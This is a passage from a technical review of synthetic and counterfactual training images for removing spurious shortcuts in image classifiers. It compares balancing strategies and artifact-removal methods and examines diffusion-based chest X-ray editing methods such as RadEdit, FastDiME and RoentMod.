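The theorem also doesn't apply if the engineer discards some of the real images. Removing 900 majority photographs of each bird type leaves 50 real images in every group. Adding the same number of synthetic images to each group then keeps background and source uninformative about bird type. The engineer can also pass every image through the generator, so that G has only one value and the theorem doesn't apply.

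### Can a network tell the two sources apart?

Current generators still leave traces that a network can learn to detect. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, used a vision-language model to caption 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears. They then gave the captions as prompts to four recent generators (FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0) so that the synthetic images would show the same content as the real ones. A network pretrained without ImageNet learned to separate the photographs from their recreations almost perfectly, although many of the recreations look photorealistic to people.

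Shrinking generated images doesn't hide their difference from real ones. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) made 60,000 images with three of the same generators and reduced them from 512 by 512 pixels to 32 by 32. They trained 17 networks to distinguish these images from real ones in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Accuracy on new images was between 97.3% and 99.9%. It fell to between 79.2% and 96.1% on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a generator absent from training. That drop is a serious problem for detecting fakes, but it offers little protection here, because a classifier trained on counterfactual images sees many examples from the generator it might learn to recognize.

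Not all of this difference consists of artifacts in the narrow sense. Template-based prompts may produce tidier scenes than photographers do, and Khan and colleagues also mention that the synthetic textures are smoother. A classifier can use any consistent difference as a shortcut, whatever its origin. According to *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (2023), many artifacts of older adversarial generators occur in most or all of a generator's images, and networks of different designs learn different subsets of them.

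Both of the 2026 teams gave their networks labels showing which images were synthetic. A bird classifier gets no such labels, so it would have to learn to detect the trace because doing so helps it predict birds. To test whether a network could at least represent a rule that depends on the source, Odunlami and colleagues trained one on correctly labeled synthetic images and incorrectly labeled real ones. Its error rate was about 0.5% on new synthetic images and 99.25% on new real ones. A single network can therefore apply opposite rules to synthetic and real images.

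They write that normal training would almost certainly never produce such a network. As evidence, they trained 90 networks of varied design on synthetic images alone. Networks that made fewer errors on synthetic images also tended to make fewer on real ones, and for images from Qwen-Image, the synthetic error rate explained 92% of the variation in the real error rate. But that training did not reward a network for switching rules, whereas the balanced bird dataset does, because a rule that switches is right on 97.4% of its images.

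Their theory describes one property that would prevent a switch. Let f(x) be the classifier's log-odds for one of two classes (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) and f*(x) the true log-odds. Suppose that f can change by at most L for each unit of distance between images, and f* by at most L*. Around each synthetic image x that the classifier gets right, there is then a safe distance

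r(x) = min( |f(x)| / L, |f*(x)| / L* )

within which the classifier also gives the best possible answer for every real image. The classifier's error on real images can exceed the lowest achievable error by at most the share of real images that lie outside all these safe zones. A generated gull that differs from a real one by a faint trace would be well inside. However, the output of an ordinary network can change very sharply, as adversarial examples show, so its safe zones may be too small to contain any real photographs.

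### Mixing the sources or separating them

To find out whether artifacts hurt classifiers in practice, Qraitem and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts that named the class and the spurious feature. They compared three ways of using the same number of synthetic images:

- *Uniform balancing* adds them to the rare groups until all groups are equally large, as in the bird example.
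- *Additive balancing* adds the same number to every group.
- *Separate stages* train a network on a balanced synthetic set first and then fine-tune it on the biased real photographs.

One of the datasets, SpuCo Animals, includes images of landbirds and waterbirds on land or water, and of big and small dogs indoors or outdoors. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over planted correlation strengths from 95% to 99.9%.

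| Training | Worst group, real images | Average group accuracy, real images | Worst group, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6 | 68.1 | – |
| Synthetic images only | 51.2 | 77.0 | – |
| Uniform balancing | 59.5 | 75.6 | 68.7 |
| Additive balancing | 48.9 | 76.8 | 80.7 |
| Real images first, then synthetic | 59.6 | 82.8 | – |
| Synthetic images first, then real | 72.6 | 83.4 | 89.2 |

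Training on synthetic images first and real images afterward beat the two methods that mix them by 13 and 24 points. Qraitem and colleagues attribute the advantage to the classifier never seeing both sources at once, so learning to tell them apart does not help it classify the images. The results are consistent with this explanation but also with others.

Uniform balancing did 10.6 points better than additive balancing on SpuCo Animals, although the error margins of 8.2 and 5.8 points make even the order uncertain. If the artifact shortcut were the main problem, uniform balancing should do worse. In the bird example, a rule based on background and source would be 97.4% accurate under uniform balancing, but only 73.7% accurate under additive balancing, which adds 450 synthetic images to each of the four groups. Apart from any artifacts, additive balancing leaves the original bias partly in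 place, with 1,400 of every 1,900 birds still on their usual background.

Reversing the order of the stages also keeps the sources apart, yet it scored 59.6%, the same as uniform balancing. Separation alone is therefore not enough, and some of the benefit must come from finishing on real photographs. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues without any planted correlation, a ResNet-50, the type of network that Qraitem and colleagues used, fell from 93.7% to 52.0% on real thumbnails after fine-tuning on synthetic ones. Training on a mixed, balanced set and then fine-tuning on the real photographs could separate the two explanations. If that worked as well as separate stages, mixing would not be the cause of the poor results.

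Qraitem and colleagues also plotted the networks' internal features in two dimensions. Real and synthetic images formed separate clusters after mixed training, but were closer together after training in separate stages. The plots confirm that the networks with mixed training had information about whether an image was real or synthetic, but they don't establish that the networks used it to choose a label, since a final layer doesn't have to use all the information from earlier layers.

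Saliency maps, which estimate how much each region of an image affects the prediction, give more direct evidence on that question. On some synthetic images, the mixed networks responded to a malformed paw with three toes instead of four, while the network trained in separate stages responded to the dog more generally. In other examples, the mixed networks responded to the floor or a man's feet, which looks more like the original background shortcut. The maps cover only a handful of images, and a network that responds to a malformed paw may be recognizing part of the dog rather than relying on the artifact.

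Accuracy on each group of synthetic test images could better show which shortcut a network has learned. A network that had learned the switching rule would do worst on synthetic waterbirds on water and synthetic landbirds on land, because those combinations are common among the real images and absent from the synthetic ones. A network that had kept the ordinary background shortcut would do worst on the opposite combinations. Qraitem and colleagues interpret the 68.7% for uniform balancing as bias against minority groups, but the figure doesn't identify the group, which is needed to tell the two shortcuts apart.

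They came close to testing whether stronger artifacts do more harm when they added blur, pixelation and noise to the synthetic images in an experiment on UTK-Face, a collection of portraits. This made it more obvious which images were synthetic. Worst-group accuracy fell by 7.0 points with uniform balancing, 7.3 with additive balancing and 5.6 with separate stages. If mixing is harmful because of artifacts, stronger artifacts should hurt the two mixing methods, uniform and additive balancing, much more than separate stages. However, the networks may already have recognized nearly every synthetic image, in which case stronger artifacts would have made the images little easier to recognize.

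The content of the pretraining set affected results on CelebA-HQ portraits, in which gender was correlated with smiling. Worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic images and 82.3% after pretraining on a balanced synthetic set. Pretraining on a synthetic set with the same bias as the real one gave 69.6%, so nearly half of the improvement came without balancing, perhaps because the network saw more faces. When the prompts didn't mention gender, worst-group accuracy reached only 77.6%, probably because the generator introduced its own imbalance between men and women.

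The learning rates could also have favored training in separate stages. In some settings, the second stage used rates as low as 10⁻⁹, while the mixing methods never went below 10⁻⁷. At 10⁻⁹, a network changes so slowly that it can hardly relearn a bias, whatever its first stage contained.

### The same photograph before and after editing

*Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) tests the artifact explanation more directly by comparing a model's predictions on original photographs with its predictions on inpainted versions, in which a generator has repainted part of the image. One training set mixed real photographs with inpainted counterfactuals to balance the groups. The other contained only synthetic images, so every group had the artifacts.

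After training on the mixed set, a captioning model tended to describe people in the inpainted test images as women. Models trained only on synthetic images made nearly the same gender predictions for the original and inpainted versions. This difference would be expected if the model trained on the mixed set had learned to associate inpainting with the group that had more inpainted images. Inpainting might also have made some people look more feminine, but that should have affected both kinds of model. This comparison is better evidence than a saliency map because it changes the source of the image while keeping most of the content the same.

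### When real photographs always mean a new class

The clearest failure comes from class-incremental learning, in which a network learns classes in batches and can't keep the photographs from earlier batches. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) replaces the missing photographs with images that Qwen-Image generates from stored captions of the originals. The main experiments split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into ten batches.

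During each training stage, every real photograph belongs to the newest batch of classes, and the older classes consist entirely of synthetic images. At test time, when all images are real, the network therefore assigned most photographs of old classes to the newest batch. Given an image's batch, it still chose well among the classes in that batch. It had kept the class-relevant content but relied on whether an image was real or synthetic to choose between old and new classes.

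The network's accuracy on all the classes learned so far, averaged over the ten stages, was 33.3%, compared with 70.5% when it was trained on real photographs of every class. A better generator made almost no difference: the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave 32.7%. Using one generator for half the classes and the other for the rest raised accuracy to 39.2% on average, perhaps because the network then had no single trace to rely on.

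Networks trained in batches tend to favor the newest classes anyway, and one trained without any replacements for the old photographs scored 24.7%. The source can't be blamed for the whole collapse on the basis of the error pattern alone. Better evidence comes from the remedy, DREAM, which weakens the features that distinguish real from synthetic images. It assumes that the features z of an image are the sum of a part that depends on its class, a part that depends on its source, and noise. It then works in three steps:

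1. Subtract the average features of real images from each real image, and those of synthetic images from each synthetic one. This gives the centered features z′.
2. Generate synthetic versions of the new classes, for which real photographs are available. For each class, find the direction in which the real images differ most from the center of the synthetic ones. Combine these directions across classes and keep the five most important as the columns of a matrix U.
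3. Shrink the features along those directions:

z̃ = (I − γUUᵀ) z′

Here I is the identity matrix, and γ sets how much to remove. The first step alone raised accuracy from 33.3% to 41.0%, shrinking the directions alone raised it to 58.5%, and doing both raised it to 67.7%. Adding a training loss that pulls synthetic features toward the real images of their class raised accuracy to 69.7%, almost as high as the accuracy from training on real photographs of every class.

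Removing the directions completely worked much worse than weakening them. Accuracy was 69.7% at γ = 0.8, which leaves a fifth of each component in place, and 56.9% at γ = 1. The researchers conclude that the directions also contain information about the classes.

The class-incremental training sets are a more extreme case than the balanced bird dataset. They contain no real images of old classes, while the bird dataset has 100 real photographs that contradict the switching rule. The baseline also had synthetic images of the new classes, so a synthetic image could belong to either an old or a new class. This didn't prevent the failure, because every real image still belonged to a new class.

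### Comparing the remedies

The bird example shows how much of the shortcut each way of building the training set would remove. The table assumes all generated images have the same trace, whether or not the generator changed their content. A *regenerated* image has passed through the generator without a requested change. The third column gives the best accuracy a classifier could reach on the training set from background and source alone, and the last column gives how much information the two together carry about the class.

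| Training set | Images | Accuracy without using the bird | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 real photographs | 2,000 | 95.0% | 0.71 |
| All real photographs, plus 1,800 synthetic minority images | 3,800 | 97.4% | 0.85 |
| All real photographs, plus 450 synthetic images in each group | 3,800 | 73.7% | 0.38 |
| All real photographs, a regenerated copy of each, and 1,800 synthetic minority images | 5,800 | 65.5% | 0.25 |
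| Regenerated copies in place of the photographs, plus 1,800 synthetic minority images | 3,800 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 50 real photographs and 450 synthetic images in each group | 2,000 | 50.0% | 0 |

When every group has the same number of synthetic images, whether an image is real or synthetic doesn't predict its class, but the real photographs keep their bias. A related method in *Data Factory with Minimal Human Effort Using VLMs* (2025) replaces each real image in a training batch with a synthetic version at a fixed probability. This gives every group the same share of synthetic images, but also leaves the bias in the real ones.

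Adding balanced synthetic images can still help when real data is plentiful. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) adds 40,000 synthetic scan slices, balanced by sex and age, to between 500 and 58,499 real ones. With the full real dataset, the synthetic slices improved both average performance and performance on the worst of ten subgroups. With 500 real slices, they made the classifier worse. The classifier trained on mixed data had better average performance than one trained on the full real dataset only when about 20,000 slices, or a third of the mixture, were real. Artifacts are one possible reason, but a small real sample also makes it harder for a network to correct for other differences between real and synthetic images.

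Editing both sides of a comparison exposes each class equally to the editor. *Balancing the Picture* (Smith, Farinha and colleagues, 2023) did this with everyday photographs from the COCO collection. It used InstructPix2Pix to edit the person in each photograph to look like a man and, separately, like a woman, while keeping the background fixed. The version that kept the person's gender also went through the editor.

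The researchers accepted an edit if more than 8% of its 50 nearest neighbors among CLIP's image embeddings were real photographs and more than half showed the requested gender. Of 11,541 photographs, 3,973 had an acceptable edit of each kind. DINO, another image network, still separated real and edited people so well that the researchers relaxed the first requirement to a single real image among 5,000 neighbors when they filtered with it. Only 571 photographs passed the DINO filter.

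The editor may also have changed one side more heavily than the other. Men appeared in 62.6% of the original photographs, so 62.6% of the edited women come from a change of gender, compared with 37.4% of the edited men. If changing a person's gender leaves a stronger trace than keeping it, a classifier could learn to associate a strong trace with "woman". Starting with equal numbers of men and women would prevent this. Smith and colleagues used their images only to measure bias in existing models and trained no classifier on them. Their work therefore shows how to edit both sides, but not whether doing so works as a control in training.

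*Regenerating every image* is the most thorough option in the table, and the all-synthetic training in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* is the best evidence for it. However, the classifier never trains on a real photograph. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) measures part of the effect on accuracy by adding generator artifacts of increasing strength to real images. Any amount lowered accuracy at telling aircraft models apart. Accuracy on the broader classes of ImageNet hardly changed until the strength reached 0.5, where the artifacts were heavy but the important details, such as an aircraft's engines, were still correct. Regeneration would therefore probably reduce accuracy only slightly when separating waterbirds from landbirds, and more when separating species of gull.

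Regenerated images are controls only if they contain the same generator traces as the edited images. An editor that replaces a forest with a lake may leave a seam around the bird that it doesn't leave when no edit is requested. Roder and Schweighofer's cut-and-paste method avoids this difference because it treats every image alike. A few regenerated images are also useful for testing, even if they aren't used for training. If a classifier's prediction often changes between a photograph and its regenerated copy, and the bird is intact in both, the classifier has probably learned to use whether an image is a photograph or generated. Researchers use a similar control to stress-test chest X-ray classifiers.

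Training in *separate stages* keeps all the real photographs, but the second stage still rewards the original background shortcut on 95% of the images. Using group DRO or resampling in that stage raised worst-group accuracy by about 3 points, averaged over Qraitem and colleagues' three datasets. Both methods also work on mixed data if real and synthetic images count as different groups. With such methods, additive balancing improved from 52.6% to 69.0%, close to the 70.3% for separate stages with ordinary training. These methods require labels for the spurious feature, and on mixed data they still depend on very few real minority images, 50 of each type in the bird example.

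Training can also control which parts of an image the classifier responds to. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) proposes guiding the gradients that measure each pixel's influence on the prediction, using the known origin of synthetic image content. It presents this as a solution for networks that learn artifacts and therefore stop improving as more synthetic data is added.

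*Removing the artifact direction* should in principle suit uniform balancing best, because the background alone is already uninformative and the switching rule fails if the network can't distinguish real from generated images. But DREAM's success may not carry over. In class-incremental learning, a real image always indicates a new class. In the balanced bird dataset, it indicates a waterbird if the background is water and a landbird if the background is land. A network that follows this rule has to combine source and background before its final layer, where the result may look like an ordinary signal for "waterbird". The difference between a photograph and its regenerated copy would then lie along the same direction that separates the classes, and removing it would also remove information the network uses to classify birds. Applying the correction to an earlier layer, before the two cues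 are combined, might avoid this.

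## Case studies: chest X-rays edited to separate disease from its companions

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and some or all of the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube inserted into that space to let the air out. On an X-ray, the drain appears as two thin parallel white lines. The pneumothorax is a dark region at the edge of the lung, and a small one is easy to miss. A classifier trained to find the disease may therefore learn to detect the drain instead. Such a classifier misses patients who haven't been diagnosed yet, because they have no drain. It also gives a false alarm when the treatment has worked but the drain is still in place.

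The pneumothorax is the class here, and the drain is the spurious feature. X-rays that show a drain without a pneumothorax break the link between the two, but they make up only 1% of CANDID-PTX, a public collection. The test set that Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) used in *RadEdit* had just 16, and they made hundreds more by editing the pneumothorax out of X-rays that showed both.

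A pneumothorax is a cause of the chest drain that appears with it, whereas a bird does not cause its background. If the patient had never had a pneumothorax, nobody would have inserted the drain, so a causally correct edit to the disease alone should remove both. Researchers need an image of the same patient with the lung expanded again and the drain still in. That requires an intervention on two variables, do(pneumothorax = absent, drain = present), but a prompt that mentions only the disease doesn't specify whether the drain should stay.

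### An edit mask and a keep mask

Pérez-García and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays from three collections, using radiology reports and lists of findings as prompts. They first tried editing with a prompt alone, as LANCE does. In one example, the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process" removed the drain along with the pneumothorax. In another, "No pneumothorax" kept most of the drain but failed to remove the pneumothorax and changed the heart, abdomen and arms. The paper gives no failure rate for these edits. Learned correlations may not explain all the damage. The edited images came from CANDID-PTX, which the model had not trained on, and the researchers suspect that editing an unfamiliar image also makes it look more like the training data.

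Next they tried DiffEdit, which predicts its own edit mask by comparing the model's output under the old and new prompts. They compared these masks with hand-drawn outlines of the pneumothorax using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas, scaled so that 100 is a perfect match. The masks scored only 18.4, and they often missed part of the disease and included the drain. Choosing the best settings for each image raised the score to 33.8, but that requires having the correct outline in advance.

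RadEdit instead takes both masks as inputs. The edit mask covers the pneumothorax and the keep mask covers the drain. The method then works as follows:

1. Add noise to the original X-ray at every noise level. Store these noisy versions x̂ₜ, along with the random terms needed to get from each one to the next.
2. Start from the noisiest version. Predict its noise once with the prompt and once without it (ε_blank).
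3. Combine the two predictions by classifier-free guidance with a weight of 15 (ε_guided), but use the result only inside the edit mask:

   ε = m_edit ⊙ ε_guided + (1 − m_edit) ⊙ ε_blank

4. Use this prediction and the stored random terms to compute a slightly cleaner image, xₜ₋₁.
5. Inside the keep mask, put back the stored original at the same noise level:

   xₜ₋₁ ← m_keep ⊙ x̂ₜ₋₁ + (1 − m_keep) ⊙ xₜ₋₁

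6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise remains.

The area outside both masks can also change, although the prompt doesn't directly influence it. This lets the surroundings adjust to the edit. DiffEdit changes nothing outside its mask, and when it added consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material), it left a visible dark gap beside the heart.

To check whether edits moved the anatomy, Pérez-García and colleagues added fluid to X-rays of healthy lungs, had a segmentation network outline the lungs in the edited images, and compared these outlines with the ones drawn on the original X-rays. The Dice score was 95.5 for unedited images, 93.9 after RadEdit and 80.1 after prompt-only editing. With an older inversion method, the score was 86.2 for RadEdit and 78.9 for prompt-only editing. Part of RadEdit's advantage therefore comes from better inversion, which did little for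 editing without masks. The scores also depend on the network, which may trace a lung's border less accurately when fluid obscures it.

### A robust classifier as a control for artifacts

Pérez-García and colleagues used the edited images to test classifiers. A biased classifier should fail on an X-ray with a drain and no pneumothorax, but a bad edit could also cause the failure. To tell these causes apart, they tested a second classifier they expected to rely less on the drain. It had trained on another collection, SIIM-ACR, to detect pneumothorax and to outline both pneumothoraxes and drains.

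They ran a similar test for Covid-19. The biased classifier trained on positive X-rays from one collection (BIMCV) and negative ones from another (MIMIC-CXR), so it could tell them apart by image style. The robust classifier trained on positive and negative cases from BIMCV alone. RadEdit removed the signs of Covid-19 and left everything else unchanged. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

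| Task | Classifier | Real test images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Biased | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Pneumothorax | Robust | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Covid-19 | Biased | 99.1 | 5.5 |
| Covid-19 | Robust | 74.4 | 76.0 |

The correct answer for every edited image is "no disease". If most edits had left an obvious pneumothorax in place, the robust classifier should have detected it and scored badly. If most edits had removed the drain, the biased classifier would have had little reason to answer "pneumothorax", but it gave that answer for 82% of the images. Together, these results make it unlikely that either failure was common, and they rule out artifacts so severe that any classifier would mistake them for disease.

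The control is less informative about smaller faults. The robust classifier still labelled 18.3% of the edited images as pneumothorax. Pérez-García and colleagues think it retains a mild bias toward the drain, but some of these images may be failed edits. If the classifier detects 90% of the remaining pneumothoraxes and gives no false positives, about 20% of the edits failed. If the drain caused all the positive results, perhaps no edits failed. The classifier could also miss a faint remnant of the disease, and because every edited image is meant to be negative, a classifier that labels too many images negative would look robust.

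The two pneumothorax classifiers also differ in training data, network design and task, so an artifact could mislead the biased one without affecting the other. Running both on regenerated copies of unedited X-rays would test this more directly. Neither classifier was trained on edited images, so the control doesn't show whether a classifier trained on them would learn artifacts as a new shortcut.

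The same control gave a less clear result for networks that outline lungs. When RadEdit added pacemakers to healthy X-rays, the Dice score fell by 12.4 points for a network trained mostly on healthy patients and by 8.2 points for one trained on a much larger set with many abnormalities. Pacemakers may be hard for both networks, or the edits may have damaged the images in ways that affected both.

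Before these tests, a filter removed poor edits, leaving 628 pneumothorax edits. The filter compares directions as LANCE does, but uses a model trained on chest X-rays and reports instead of CLIP. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that this model may be biased and that its score is unsuited to detecting the artifacts from LANCE and DiffEdit. A good score also doesn't establish that the drain is still in the edited image.

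### Removing the device instead of the disease

RadEdit needs outlines of the disease and the drain, which few collections have. FastDiME, one of the editors in Bender and colleagues' experiments, works without these outlines. Weng, Pegios and colleagues introduced it in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) to remove the device and leave the disease. A classifier trained to recognize the device guides each step of the diffusion process. From halfway through, the program also estimates the finished image and marks the areas that differ clearly from the original. It enlarges these areas slightly to form the edit mask and restores everything outside the mask to the original.

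On X-rays with pacemakers, this mask reduced the average pixel change by 17% without weakening the edit. But the mask only marks where the guidance changed the image, so if the guidance alters the disease as well as the device, the mask will include the disease. Weng and colleagues recognize that their generator may change disease features, and reduce the risk by training the device classifier only on patients who have the disease. Since all of these patients have the disease, its presence can't help the classifier predict the device. Its severity could still help if sicker patients receive more devices.

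FastDiME removed pacemakers much more convincingly than drains. On a scale from 0 to 1, the device classifier's confidence changed by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers and 0.22 for drains. Drains may be harder to remove because they are thin and overlap the lung in the image. The smaller change may also reflect lower classifier confidence in the drains before editing.

A failed edit can make a biased classifier look unbiased. Weng and colleagues trained one classifier on data in which every patient with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker, and another on data in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain. Both learned the shortcut. Each had an AUC of 98% on test images with the same link, but on balanced images the AUC was 58% for the heart classifier and 65% for the pneumothorax classifier. Edits meant to remove the pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart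 by 0.40 on average, while edits meant to remove the drain lowered the predicted probability of a pneumothorax by only 0.04. Adding a drain to an X-ray without one raised the predicted probability of a pneumothorax by 0.22. The classifier evidently responded to drains, so the removal edits most likely left many of them detectable.

*MaskMedPaint* (Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi, 2024) leaves the diseased area unchanged and repaints the rest of the image. It uses a diffusion model fine-tuned on about 100 unlabeled images from the setting where the classifier will be used, so nobody has to describe the spurious feature in words. In one test, on photographs of skin lesions, every malignant lesion in the training data appeared with a ruler and every benign one without. The edits were meant to break this link, but they removed the ruler from only 46.9% of the malignant images and added one to 39.3%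 of the benign images. If each original had one edited copy, the presence or absence of a ruler would still match the lesion type in about 80% of the combined set.

Accuracy on the rare combinations, malignant without a ruler and benign with one, rose from 14.6% to 34.4%. This is still below the 50% expected from guessing, so the classifier still followed the ruler more often than the lesion. Accuracy on the usual combinations fell from 93.0% to 74.6%. Blanking out everything around the lesion worked about as well, with 38.5% on the rare combinations, although the error margin was wide. A reference classifier trained on a larger set with many examples of the rare combinations reached 74.2%.

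### When the disease and the spurious feature overlap

Masks work best when the disease and the spurious feature are in different places. Pérez-García and colleagues assume this is mostly true, and Jin and colleagues warn that their method may fail when the spurious feature extends into the protected region. Chest drains are difficult because the tube goes into the same space as the leaked air, so their outlines can cross.

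In RadEdit, the keep mask takes priority because step 5 comes last. Where a drain runs through a pneumothorax, the program restores the original drain and everything else inside the mask. The masked strip can be fairly wide because the method works on a compressed image in which each cell represents 8 by 8 pixels, and because the researchers widened the hand-drawn outlines, which often missed the edges. Some of the old pneumothorax may therefore remain along the drain. Giving the edit mask priority would avoid this but put the drain at risk.

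An enlarged heart is also difficult to edit because shrinking it exposes lung that the heart had covered, so the edit has to redraw both organs and move the border between them. Pérez-García and colleagues could not use RadEdit to test how networks that outline the lungs handle enlarged hearts, because the edit would also have changed the correct outlines. Pacemaker wires end in the heart, so a mask for the disease would have to cover them there.

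A spurious feature may not be confined to one part of an image. X-rays from different hospitals differ in contrast, framing and sharpness, and no mask can separate these properties from the patient's lungs. Jin and colleagues tried to give X-rays from MIMIC-CXR the style of a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A classifier trained on the original and edited images had an AUC of 54.6% on the NIH X-rays, compared with 49.0% without the edits and 50% for guessing. The region that the mask protected presumably kept its original contrast, so images with each disease label would still contain some evidence of which hospital they came from.

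The Covid-19 test avoids this problem by editing the disease. Signs of Covid-19 appear in specific places, unlike the hospital's style, so the program can change the lungs inside the marked boxes and keep the rest. To help with the planted link between sex and pleural effusion, an editor could similarly remove the fluid around the lungs and leave the patient's sex alone. But as with Diffusion Driven Balancing, a failed edit produces a wrong label. If an edit fails to remove a pneumothorax, the image still enters the training set as "no pneumothorax".

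### Pacemakers and enlarged hearts

Labels are often too broad to show which accompanying feature a generator has linked to a disease. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025), Kumar, Kriz and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on about 170,000 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The labels grouped pacemakers, tubes and other equipment together as "support devices". When the researchers prompted the model to remove an enlarged heart, it also removed the pacemaker but left the other devices. The model had apparently linked enlarged hearts to pacemakers in particular.

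The model may have removed the pacemaker partly because the new prompt didn't mention devices. The original prompt described an X-ray with an enlarged heart "and support devices", and the new one said only that the heart was not enlarged. A learned link between enlarged hearts and pacemakers would explain why the model removed the pacemaker and left the other devices, but a better test would include "and support devices" in both prompts to rule out the change in wording.

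Kumar, Kriz and colleagues show this failure through examples and don't report how often it occurs. For edits to disease, their model changed a disease classifier's output more than an older causal model did (0.89 compared with 0.81) and stayed closer to the original pixels, but neither of these overall scores measures whether the pacemaker is still there.

Radiologists can check for such changes directly. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined an existing X-ray generator with a standard image-to-image program to add a finding without a mask. They requested eight different findings for each of 100 X-rays with no documented disease, which gave 800 edited images. Two readers who did not know the prompts each examined half the images.

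The readers considered 93% of the images realistic. For six of the findings, 89 to 99% of the images showed the requested finding, including 92% for an enlarged heart and 99% for a lung mass. The rates were lower for emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), and the two readers disagreed more often about these findings.

The edits also added unrequested findings. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images meant to show edema (fluid in the lungs) and in 35 to 50% of the images for each of the other findings. Cooke and colleagues consider the 92% figure reasonable because heart disease often causes edema. A hernia or a lung mass would not explain an enlarged heart in the same way. Edema also appeared in half of the images meant to show nodules.

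The readers saw no unedited X-rays, so the study can't show how many of these hearts they would have called enlarged before the edit. If that number were high, the edits did less damage than the figures suggest. Cooke and colleagues also point out that the lack of real images may have inflated the realism score.

These side effects make the next experiment harder to interpret. Cooke and colleagues added one finding to normal X-rays and measured how four existing classifiers' scores for the other findings changed. With Ark+, a large model for reading chest X-rays, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues interpret such changes as shortcut learning, but if the edit also enlarged the heart, a higher score for an enlarged heart is partly correct. The evidence for shortcut learning is stronger for findings that the readers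 rarely saw unless the edit was meant to add them.

For training, they used the readers' results to correct the labels. For example, if an image was generated to show edema, they set its target for "enlarged heart" to the share of edema images in which readers had seen one, rather than assuming that the heart was normal. This doesn't identify which images have the side effect, but it avoids labeling all the hearts as normal.

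One study compared a classifier trained on 65,315 real X-rays from NIH and 136,000 synthetic ones with an existing network trained only on NIH images. On NIH test images, the AUC rose from 77% to 96% for edema and from 83% to 89% for lung masses. On PadChest, a Spanish collection that neither the classifier nor the generator had trained on, the AUC rose only from 78% to 81% for edema and fell from 86% to 85% for masses. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the edits, because the existing network had a different split between training and test images. The generator had also trained on MIMIC-CXR, which gave the new classifier indirect access to a second hospital's data.

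The old shortcut treated any disease as evidence for all the others, but the edits introduced the opposite correlation. Each synthetic X-ray was supposed to gain only one finding, and the classifier learned to underestimate one finding when another was present. Cooke and colleagues call this "reverse" shortcut learning and suggest adding several findings to the same image.

### Copying the original back

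The simplest way to protect a drain or a heart is to copy the original pixels back after the edit. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, published in October, test how much this step achieves alone. Their editor runs two versions of the diffusion process from the same noisy X-ray, one with the instruction and one without. At each of 50 steps, a small network produces a gate M, a map of values between 0 and 1 that determines how much of each version to use at each location:

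z = M ⊙ u_edit + (1 − M) ⊙ u_source

Here u_edit and u_source are the next states of the two versions, and z becomes the new state of the edit. After the last step, the program turns the average of the final 25 gates into a mask A. It then combines the generated image y with the original x:

x* = (1 − A) ⊙ x + A ⊙ y

The gate affects what the model generates, whereas the mask only determines how much of the result to use. To measure the gate's contribution, Afaq and Raza used the same data and training budget to train a *composition-only* control, which copies original pixels back but has no gate during generation. They also ran RadEdit and two other editors, InstructX2X and PRISM, on the same 2,400 requests to add or remove one of six findings. An edit counted as valid if it made the requested change, left other findings and devices alone, and produced an image of acceptable quality. All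 figures are percentages.

| Editor | Requested change made | Unwanted change | Valid edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and composition | 97.4 | 0.8 | 93.5 |
| Composition only | 96.3 | 1.4 | 91.8 |
| RadEdit | 92.0 | 7.0 | 82.7 |
| InstructX2X | 92.8 | 8.0 | 79.1 |
| PRISM | 93.2 | 9.0 | 78.3 |

The gate raised the share of valid edits by only 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.8). The composition-only control already beat RadEdit by 9.1 points, so the gate explains little of the difference between the two methods. In a further test, replacing the learned gate with another of equal area during generation, while keeping the final mask fixed, lowered the share of valid edits to 91.9%. Replacing the final mask while keeping the generated image fixed lowered it to 90.9%. The learned gate and the final mask therefore both help, and the mask's location matters slightly more.

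A weak editing model can also achieve low error in the protected regions by copying pixels. When Afaq and Raza removed the part of the training that rewarded the requested change, the average error in those regions fell to its lowest value, but only 77.8% of the edits were valid.

Two readers then assessed edits for 240 requests without knowing which editor had made each image. They judged 224 edits valid for the full method, 220 for composition only and 197 for RadEdit. The difference of four between the first two is too small to confirm the gate's small benefit, but the gap to RadEdit is much clearer. The readers' rates of unwanted change (1.7%, 2.1% and 7.1%) are close to those in the full test, which makes it less likely that the editor succeeded by exploiting an automatic scorer.

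RadEdit's result depends on the masks it is given, and MIMIC-CXR has few of the detailed outlines that CANDID-PTX provides, so this comparison may understate what RadEdit can do. PRISM and RoentMod both edit without masks, so it is surprising that PRISM made unwanted changes in only 9% of edits while RoentMod enlarged the heart in at least a third. The models were trained differently, but the studies also requested different edits and defined unwanted changes differently, so the rates are not directly comparable.

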